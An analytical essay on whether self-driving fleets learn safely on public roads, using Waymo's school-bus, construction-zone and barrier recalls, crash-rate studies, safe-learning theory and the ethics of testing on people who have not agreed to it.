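Waymo detected a single odd event much faster than it recognised a fault in the whole fleet. Its monitoring recorded the first known event before police issued any of the 12 citations, all of which came after September 22, but engineers did not recognise the event as part of a pattern until October. The first repaired car was on the road 44 days after the event, and the last one 56 days after it.

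A staged release limits the damage if the fix is bad, but leaves the known fault in some cars for longer. It also creates a natural experiment, because cars with the old and new versions drive in the same cities on the same days. Citations would have been too rare to reveal a difference. At a rate of 12 in about 50 days, the whole fleet would have received only about three during the 12-day release. Waymo could have learned more by comparing how the two versions behaved at every stopped school bus, whether or not a citation followed.

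Regression tests can also miss rare damage. Guan and Li's edited policy failed in 0.9% of the simulated scenarios that had been safe before the edit. A test suite of 100 of those scenarios, chosen at random, would have had a 41% chance of missing every failure. A company can do better by choosing scenarios close to the change, but in the school-bus case the change was to prediction and the failure was in the decision to wait. Even a test with a stopped school bus might have passed if nothing in the test made the software treat the car as being in the way.

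Outsiders sometimes detect errors that a fleet's own records may not flag. A car that speeds through a school zone because it fails to detect that the zone is active will record an ordinary drive. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with three links to videos as evidence. NHTSA opened a review of the petition on October 9, 2026, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The allegation remains unproven, and the review lists no crashes. A company would have to check recorded speeds against a separate, reliable record of when each school zone was active to find such an error itself.

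### Why more failure data can fail to help

A company that trains on as many of its failures as possible can make its driving policy worse. Suppose one merge in 1,000 goes wrong, and engineers build a training set in which half the merges are failures. A policy trained on this set without correction will overestimate the danger of merging by a factor of 500 and may not merge into gaps that are safe. The engineers can correct for this with importance sampling, weighting each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, but then the failures have almost as little influence on training as they had in the original data.

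Failures also tend to occur one at a time. A policy trained on a single recording may learn to brake for one van on one street without learning anything about vans in general. Guan and Li found that retraining the whole network can also disturb unrelated behaviour.

Some takeover records contain no failure, since drivers also take over when the car is driving well. *DRARL*, from Tsinghua University, tries to find the reason for each takeover before training on it. A separate model estimates whether something in the scene was unlike the situations the policy had learned to handle. If it finds nothing unusual, the program treats the takeover as casual and leaves the policy unchanged. If it finds something, such as another vehicle behaving oddly, the program builds an imagined training environment around that feature. The policy then practises on many variations of the situation instead of a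 single recording.

The team tested this on takeovers recorded by real robotaxis. The retrained policy handled both the original cases and others with similar causes, and it did not become overly cautious. This is a weaker test than letting the retrained policy drive a robotaxi, because the imagined environment only estimates how other road users would respond. The method also depends on the error having been caused by unfamiliarity. A policy can fail in a familiar situation because it has learned the wrong priority, and a detector that detects only unusual scenes could misclassify that takeover as casual.

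### Letting a new policy drive only where it is better

Another way to protect against bad training is to keep the old policy available. Zhong Cao, Kun Jiang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* that more training data does not always improve a driving policy. In their method, a learned policy drives only where the data so far give enough confidence that it will do better than a default policy, which drives everywhere else.

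An invented example shows how such a rule works. Suppose the default policy scores 80 on average when it passes a parked delivery van. The learned policy has averaged 90, and its scores vary from drive to drive with a standard deviation of 20. A cautious estimate of its true average is

observed average − 1.645 × 20/√n,

where n is the number of drives. The true average has only a 5% chance of producing data that put this estimate above it.

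| Drives so far | Observed average | Cautious estimate | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 73.6 | Default policy |
| 25 | 90 | 83.4 | Learned policy |
| 36 | 84 | 78.5 | Default policy |

After four drives, the learned policy looks better, but its results could easily be due to luck. After 25, even the cautious estimate is above 80, so the learned policy takes over. In the last row, the default policy takes control again because some bad drives have lowered the learned policy's average. The method is "dynamic" in that the program revises its confidence as data come in. C-HAC, the method from the Tianjin campus trials, uses a similar comparison to choose between a human-guided policy and its copy.

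Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. The combined system matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of training. This is more useful to a fleet than a high final score, because the public shares the road with every intermediate version.

This protection depends on the default policy and the score. If the default policy also drives past school buses, switching back to it doesn't fix the problem. If the score rewards progress and has no penalty for passing a bus illegally, the program will assign high confidence to a policy that breaks the law. When a company makes many comparisons, a worse policy can also be chosen by chance. If a learned policy is slightly worse than the default in 1,000 kinds of situation, a 5% error rate could let it drive in nearly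 50 of them.

Such a check might have caught Waymo's August fault, since the earlier release did not show the behaviour. But it would have had to treat stopped school buses as a separate situation and collect enough encounters with them before relying on the new predictions.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2, 2025, when all 3,067 affected cars already had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. However, the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. Some could have involved cars without the update, which did not reach the last cars until November 17.

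*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car with no one inside approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from an office: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

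The updated software waited correctly, as the recall intended, until the assistant's answer arrived, so more training on when to wait would not by itself prevent a repeat. A repair might give assistants a better view, or require a second opinion when the car's sensors detect a stop arm. Using the assistant's answer as a training label could even teach the car to mistake active signals for inactive ones. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

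On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars, to investigate whether the fix was adequate and why incidents continued. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Opening the query does not establish that the fix failed.

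Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't by itself show that the fix failed, because the period after it was also much longer. By Waymo's account, the first known event came eight weeks before the update was complete. Nearly 51 weeks then passed before NHTSA opened its query. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second, so that 60% came after the fix. Even if schools were closed for 10 of those 51 weeks, the rate would have fallen from 1.25 incidents a week to about 0.4, a reduction of 70%. The true numbers could also show no improvement. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell.

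The public counts of school bus violations do not settle the question either, because each measures something slightly different and none comes with the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered. Claims Journal reports 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. That count starts before the August release, so the explanation in Waymo's recall report would not cover any violations from before the release. Waymo counted 12 citations related to the fault.

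Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it, and the period includes the summer holidays. A count of how many stopped buses the cars encountered, and how many they passed illegally, would be far more informative. By the rule of three, 3,000 stopped buses in a row without an illegal pass would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could then compare that with the rate for human drivers, which its safety board considered before the recall but its report does not give.

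The violations continued after the update, and at least one later violation involved a human error that the update did not address.

### Why did the cars return to closed freeway lanes?

In the construction-zone case, Waymo recognised the problem much faster, but its repairs did not last. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), first filed on June 17, describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones in the spring. Waymo's safety committee met the day after each of the two largest groups of entries and restricted freeway driving both times.

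| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet dealt with closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later decided on a recall |
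| June 16 to 29 | – | Waymo updated all 3,871 cars and resumed freeway driving from June 25 |
| November | Three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo filed two more recalls |

In the April events, cars missed signs for closures that road authorities had planned. Better information about planned closures could prevent many of these events. In May, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone. Others gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, so that, as with the school buses, a reasonable aim overrode a more important one. The April measures did not prevent the May entries, which had different causes.

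Waymo's June report described the remedy only in general terms, but the amended report it filed on July 2 is more specific. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. The last two changes are meant to reduce the harm when a car still enters a zone by mistake.

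Neither version includes a test result that would show how much the risk had fallen. The July report does show that every car received the update within two weeks. In a recall of ordinary cars, the share of owners who bring them in for repair is an important measure of success. A company that owns its whole fleet and updates it by software can easily reach 100%, so for such a fleet this figure gives little information about safety.

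Waymo drove on freeways for about 20 weeks between resuming service and the California order. Even if no car had entered a closure in that time, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the rate of such occasions at 3/20 a week, or about eight a year. Counting cars instead of occasions would make this estimate look too precise. Seven cars made the error on one day in May because they ran the same software and met similar conditions, so they provided much less evidence than seven independent failures would have. For the same reason, thousands of cars passing one well-marked closure safely would provide little evidence of how the fleet handles an unusual one.

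California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its restriction on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV judged Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The department noted that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and it will keep the restriction in place until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. Waymo stressed that the entries near Burlingame caused no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV did not wait for an injury before acting. With a car travelling at freeway speed among road workers, the first collision might well have been serious rather than minor.

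MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, so Waymo can't use driverless trips on California freeways to prove that a new fix works there. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo will have to rely more on simulation, closed tracks and cars with human supervisors. A track can reproduce the cones and signs of the known incidents exactly, but new arrangements of cones will keep appearing on real freeways.

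About a week after the order, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to press reports summarised in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. One concerned cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. According to one press report, the number of cars was 3,871, the same as in the June recall, and Waymo had already deployed an update for the problem with emergency commands.

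In the meantime, keeping the cars off freeways reliably prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo took a similar approach in another recall in spring 2026, when, according to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps by April 20 while it developed a permanent remedy. Narrowing the operating limits protects people immediately, whereas a software fix needs evidence that it works before anyone can rely on it. But narrower limits also stop the fleet from collecting experience in the conditions it handles worst.

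### A fix that appears to have lasted

Waymo had more success preventing collisions with chains and gates. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. The cars had either detected the barrier poorly or responded to it wrongly. Waymo had already identified the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and it continued to improve the software through several releases. Waymo reported that the release of November 7, 2024, which reached the whole fleet by December 26, made such collisions much less likely.

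The dates provide a rough check on that claim. Nine of the collisions happened in the 287 days between February 28 and December 11, 2024. At that rate, the fleet would have had about four more between December 26, 2024, and May 12, 2025, when Waymo filed the report, but the report lists none. If the software had made no difference, the chance of a gap that long would have been about 1.4%. At half the earlier rate, it would still have been only 12%.

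This is the best evidence in Waymo's recall reports on barriers, school buses and construction zones that a repair worked, but it depends on the list of collisions being complete up to the filing date, which Waymo does not state. The last listed collision also happened during the staged release, and the report does not show whether that car had the new software.

This fault was easier to repair than the others for three reasons. A collision with a gate is hard to overlook or dispute, so detecting it did not depend on a police officer or a passer-by with a phone. The correct behaviour is also simple, because a car should never drive into a closed gate, whatever other vehicles are doing. At a stopped school bus or a row of cones, by contrast, the car has to work out what the scene means and weigh it against other aims, sometimes with help from a person who may be wrong. Finally, engineers can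 put up a chain on a test track and approach it hundreds of times at different speeds and in different light.

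## How much harm does learning on the road do, and can later safety repay it?

Waymo's collisions with chains and gates hurt nobody, and the fix improved every car in the fleet. Other lessons came from failures that injured people, and some harms never appear in crash reports. Whether later safety gains outweigh these harms depends largely on how far the fleet drives afterwards and whether the cars could have learned the same thing somewhere safer.

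### What learning costs

Injuries and damage are the easiest harms to count. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA to find 736 crashes on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024 in which a car capable of driving without supervision was driving itself. None of these crashes killed anyone. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police. The self-driving car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 23 of those 159, so self-driving cars' own errors explain only part of the harm.

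Cautious driving takes longer. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's simulations, the CPO algorithm became safer when given a forecast of danger but completed fewer drives. If caution adds 30 seconds to each of a million trips, passengers lose about 8,300 hours, and drivers stuck behind the cars lose time too. Hesitant cars might also get hit from behind more often, though Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 40% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers (95% interval: 65% fewer to 3% more).

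Supervising a fleet takes far more hours than supervising the short campus trials at Tianjin did. A fleet that explores for 10 million miles at an average of 25 miles an hour needs 400,000 hours of supervision, or about 200 people working full time for a year.

New training can also make a driving system lose skills it already had, as happened when Guan and Li retrained a whole driving network. Waymo's August 2025 release similarly made its cars worse at handling stopped school buses on real roads. A team that counts only the errors that training fixes, and not the ones it introduces, will overstate the benefit.

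### Why a learner can't be sure of avoiding disaster

Careful methods reduce this harm, but a learner that starts with no knowledge can't guarantee that it will avoid a disaster. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The learner has two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it can't go back.

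Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every error, for example because it restarts after each attempt. SafeOpt avoids it by using the designer's prior knowledge. A learner can also avoid it by asking for help.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out what asking can achieve. At each step the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps is then

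μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The learner's *regret* is the mentor's value of this product minus the learner's. The learner never observes μ, because after a car survives a merge, the only feedback is that it survived.

Their first result is that if the learner asks the mentor on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, its regret in the worst case goes to 1 as T grows. This means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even where the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict the right action in the next. A learner that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but the risks accumulate. If a learner makes a million decisions, gets half of them wrong, and each wrong one has a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, its chance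 of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

The second result is positive, but it needs some assumptions:

- The learner can ask at any step. The mentor should also be almost always safe, because the guarantee covers only the gap between learner and mentor.
- Lessons carry over between similar situations. If the learner copies what the mentor did in situation x′ when it is in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between them. The learner doesn't need to know L.
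- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when errors are harmless. The formal condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, or a finite *VC dimension* with situations that are spread out rather than chosen exactly by an adversary. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of decisions the family can reproduce.

The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and asks the mentor at random moments to see which candidates agree with the mentor. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every situation where it has seen the mentor choose the action it is about to take. As T grows, the total regret and the share of steps spent asking both go to zero. The 2025 paper extends the result to a learner that must also earn a high reward, in a world with irreversible states and no restarts.

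The upper limit on how often the car asks for help can take a very long time to fall. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on the share of steps on which it asks shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. With n = 1, the limit falls to 10% after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten decisions a second. With n = 10, it takes 10⁴² steps, which at the same rate is far longer than the age of the universe. These are worst-case limits, and a real car might need much less help, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

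A car also has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and get an answer from its mentor before it must act, which is easier at a stopped school bus than during a motorway merge. Even then, the mentor may be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about a school bus in Austin.

### When does a lesson repay its harm?

If a company can't rule out all harm, it can at least estimate whether a lesson is worth the risk. Suppose a fleet normally has one injury crash per million miles, and exploring raises that rate by 10% for 10 million miles. The expected cost is one extra crash. If the lesson then cuts the rate by 5%, it prevents 0.05 crashes per million miles, so the fleet has to drive 20 million miles to prevent one crash and break even. In general,

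break-even distance = exploration distance × (increase while exploring / reduction afterwards).

The fleet's normal crash rate cancels out, so a dangerous fleet and a safe one break even after the same distance.

| Case | Reduction due to road learning | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 20 million miles |
| The new training also damages old skills, adding 2% to the rate | 3% | 33 million miles |
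| Simulation could have produced a 4% reduction | 1% | 100 million miles |
| Simulation could have taught the whole lesson just as soon | 0 | never |
| The extra crash kills someone, and only deaths count | 5% | 1.4 billion miles |

If the developer could have learned the same lesson as soon in simulation, the extra crash achieved nothing, however safe the fleet becomes. If simulation would have taken longer, the road trial's only benefit is the added safety over the miles driven in between. Waymo's driverless fleet averaged about 12 million miles a month from January 2025 to June 2026, so it would cover the break-even distance in about seven weeks. Simulation would have been the better choice if it delayed the lesson by less than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 11 months, so a small company has more time to find a safer way to learn.

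The last row uses the ratio of one death to about 71 reported injuries among human drivers, so preventing one death takes about 71 times as many miles as preventing one injury crash. That calculation applies after a death has happened. Before the trial, the expected number of deaths also breaks even after 20 million miles if the extra crash is no more likely than others to be fatal. Breaking even takes longer if exploration causes unusually severe crashes. Testing how a car enters freeway construction zones, for example, needs a much larger benefit to justify it than testing how it parks.

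Injury crashes alone are too rare to check the example. The exploring fleet would expect 11 crashes instead of 10, but a fleet with no added risk would have 11 or more about 42% of the time. For a 50% chance of detecting the 5% improvement, the company would have to drive about 3 billion miles with each version. It would pass the break-even point long before it could tell whether the lesson had worked, so it has to rely on more frequent events, such as near-misses of the kind it is trying to prevent.

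### Does waiting cost more lives?

The best-known argument for accepting some early harm comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 possible futures Kalra and Groves examined.

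| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when first sold | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting therefore leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though people adopt the later cars faster. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the report as finding that early introduction saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in every combination the researchers explored.

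The main objection is that the result depends on the assumption that the cars become safer through road miles. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that waiting could lead to about as many deaths as early introduction if safety improved rapidly without widespread use, but calls this implausible. The model can't settle the question, because users supply the pace of improvement and the model only calculates the resulting deaths (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). Evidence since 2017 makes rapid improvement without deployment more plausible for some skills. For example, GIGAFLOW's cars learned to merge entirely in simulation, but they did not learn how human drivers respond to a driverless car.

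In RAND's argument, the early cars are already safer than human drivers on their first day, so on average they cause no extra harm that later safety must make up for. Kalra and Groves therefore do not show that a company may release a car that drives worse than people because it will improve. Regulators would also struggle to apply the 10% threshold to deaths. At the 2025 US death rate, a fleet that really was 10% safer would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles to have an even chance of showing it.

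A bad crash can also delay the benefits of self-driving cars for everyone. Kalra told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry, and that the best time to introduce the cars is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes shut down whole programmes at Uber, after the 2018 death, and at Cruise, after a car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of the self-driving company Nuro when the report appeared, and states that neither he nor his companies influenced it.

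Airbags are a precedent for a safety technology whose later benefits far outweighed its early harm. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite estimates that airbags caused 320 deaths up to January 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1975 to 2017. Engineers changed early designs that were dangerous to some occupants. Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, and their comparison doesn't address whether the people harmed had agreed to the risk. It also doesn't show that every safety technology will eventually do more good than harm.

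### What have robotaxis achieved so far?

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. Compared with its estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, a difference of 841 crashes. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58, a reduction of 95%. The reduction in injury crashes was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, at 48%.

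The IIHS study is an independent check on a smaller record of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, up to the end of 2024. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Each cell below gives Waymo's rate, then the human rate, per million miles.

| Area | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Injury crashes, IIHS | All reportable crashes, IIHS |
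|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.25 / 1.33 | 1.10 / 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.31 / 1.27 | 1.56 / 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.39 / 1.73 | 1.16 / 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0 / 1.42 | 3.60 / 3.48 |
| All areas | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.28 / 1.49 | 1.28 / 4.06 |

Austin is the exception, with a rate 3% above that of human drivers. But Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, and the rate is based on two crashes. So few crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo later reported an injury crash rate 84% below its human benchmark over 21 million miles in Austin.

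Estimates of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's figure for injury crashes by human drivers there is more than five times the IIHS figure. Waymo adds an allowance for crashes that people never report and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous. IIHS averages over the whole urban area and leaves out Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes by either method, but the reduction is 90% by one and 76% by the other. Part of the advantage also comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Waymo's cars were empty in 31 of their 64 reportable crashes in the IIHS study.

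These figures allow a rough estimate for Waymo's whole programme. At the IIHS human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 reportable crashes, so Waymo's 64 were 139 fewer. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had another 25 in the same period while a human was supervising. Even if all 25 were extra harm, the reduction of 139 is more than five times as large. It is still larger than the harm if all 70 reportable crashes by other companies are added. However, the estimate starts in 2021, so it leaves out the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car. It also counts a dented door and a serious injury as one crash each. It doesn't show that exploration on public roads produced the reduction, since Waymo also trained its cars in simulation.

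#### Tesla's incomplete record

Tesla has published much less. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported the company's claim in July 2026. If "notable" means serious enough to report to the police, the crash rate could be as high as 7.9 per million miles by the rule of three, almost twice the human rate in the IIHS study. Human drivers would cover 380,000 miles without a reportable crash about one time in five.

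In November, Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes in the two months since Tesla launched its Cybercab service. Judging that record also requires the number of miles driven, because eight crashes would be good over 10 million miles but terrible over 100,000. Crash reports also vary greatly in severity. In one report, listed in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a car drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and a passenger afterward reported seeking medical care.

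Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes involving the company's robotaxis have grown faster than the miles they drive. That would be worrying, but a fleet that expands into busier streets can show the same trend without driving any worse.

### Why these rates say little about exploring

Waymo's 271.3 million miles leave out most of its exploration, because the company approves each software release before it drives without a human, and the published rates exclude the supervised driving that comes first. The 25 supervised crashes are the closest thing to a public record of the harm done during that testing, but Waymo does not publish the supervised mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

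Pooling many releases also hides a bad one. If one release had doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate for 10 million miles, it would have caused about seven extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82.1% to 81.5%. A dangerous release can also have no effect on these rates. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, for example.

A falling crash rate doesn't prove that the cars learned from their miles, either. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. If the true rate had stayed the same, a fall at least that large would still happen by chance more than a tenth of the time. The mix of cities also changed. Scanlon and colleagues report that early testing in San Francisco took place in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average, while the later commercial service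 drove in areas where they crashed over 30% more. A company that explores on easy streets and then expands to harder ones can therefore improve a great deal while its crash rate stays flat.

Comparing the old and new versions during a staged release would be more informative. To measure the harm from exploring, researchers would need the number of crashes, near-misses and miles for each version, including supervised miles. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, separately for supervised and driverless driving. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate from the 25 supervised crashes, though they still couldn't separate one software version from the next.

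## Is it fair to expose other road users to a system that is still learning?

Better crash data could show whether learning on public roads saves more people than it hurts, but not whether it is fair to the people it hurts. When a learning car first pulls into a three-second gap, the driver behind bears part of the risk, while the company benefits from what the car learns if the merge works. That driver never agreed to the trial, may not know about it, and can't avoid it without leaving the motorway.

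After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, John Simpson of the US group Consumer Watchdog said companies were "using you and me as human guinea pigs", according to Planetizen's *The Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). His organisation wanted a national moratorium on public tests.

### Why nobody can opt out

In the doctoral thesis *Prototype Ethics* (Delft University of Technology), Mollen (2025) uses the term *coupling* for the way a road test joins two previously separate choices, using the street and taking part in an experiment. Once the test cars arrive, anyone who uses the street is also a test subject and can refuse only by staying off it. In Tempe, Mollen notes, nobody told the residents that the test was happening.

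A toll road also couples two choices, because drivers can't use it without paying. But they know about the toll, and a newly built toll road doesn't take away a free road they already had. When a system is tested on an existing street, people may not know about the test, and it can take away their option of using that street without being part of an experiment. Mollen argues that how serious the coupling is depends on how much the street matters to a person, how dangerous the experiment is, and how much control the person has over the arrangement. A mediocre driving policy is therefore worse on the only road to a hospital than on a street people can easily avoid.

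Labelling self-driving cars would give other road users back a little control, since a cyclist who recognises one can hang back. *UK public want self-driving cars to be labelled* (Space Daily, 2022) reports that 86% of 4,860 people surveyed in Britain wanted such labels.

### Can road tests follow the rules of medical research?

Medical researchers ask each volunteer for informed consent. Millar and Hepner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, want public tests of robots and AI to come closer to that standard, at least by telling people they are subjects of an experiment.

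Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that individual consent can't work for most technology. Experimenters can't identify everyone affected, one refusal would block even a very useful project, and nobody can explain risks that are still unknown. Suppose 500 test cars each pass 200 people an hour for ten hours a day, making a million encounters. If one person in 1,000 refused, the cars would have to find a way to avoid 1,000 encounters a day.

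Martin and Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, any one member can still veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result still counts as consent.

He prefers to treat a new technology as a social experiment and judge it by 16 conditions derived from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Because a majority could sacrifice a minority, he adds that subjects should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, that vulnerable people should receive extra protection or a particular benefit, and that hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly.

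A technology is experimental, in his sense, while people have little experience of operating it. The amount of experience needed depends on the effect in question. After fifty years of nuclear power, people still have very little experience of storing waste for 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, a new Waymo release that handles school buses differently is experimental, even though the company's service on a dry street in Phoenix may no longer be.

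Commercial fleets can meet some of van de Poel's conditions. They can scale up gradually, monitor the results and stop, as Waymo did when it restricted its own freeway driving in the spring of 2026. Letting people withdraw is much harder. Mollen concludes that companies can't uphold the right to withdraw, or informed consent, without severely altering such tests. A pedestrian who objects can't keep the cars off a road, but a public authority can withdraw on everyone's behalf, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Van de Poel also requires experimenters to contain risks "as far as reasonably possible", and a company and an injured cyclist may disagree about what is reasonable.

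### What would a right against risk allow?

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. An absolute right would forbid all driving, since every trip slightly raises a stranger's chance of injury. A threshold below which risks don't count would be hard to justify, because theories of rights traditionally forbid even small violations, such as stealing a penny. Hansson therefore looks for the conditions that override the right, and works through five rules. The last two columns apply these rules to roads.

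| Others may expose a person to a risk only if … | Ordinary driving | A car that explores in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. a greater benefit outweighs it, whoever receives the benefit | Allowed | Allowed if later safety outweighs early harm |
| 2. that person receives the greater benefit | Forbidden, because strangers' trips do nothing for that person | Forbidden for nearly everyone outside the car |
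| 3. rule 2 holds, or several people run the same risk in a system that benefits that person | Allowed | Doubtful, because other road users don't run tests on the company |
| 4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage | Allowed | Allowed if that person gains enough safety or service |
| 5. rule 4 holds and the system is equitable | Allowed if the system is fair | Allowed only with a fair share of the gains |

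Hansson chooses rule 5 as a preliminary proposal. He rejects rule 4 because it would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

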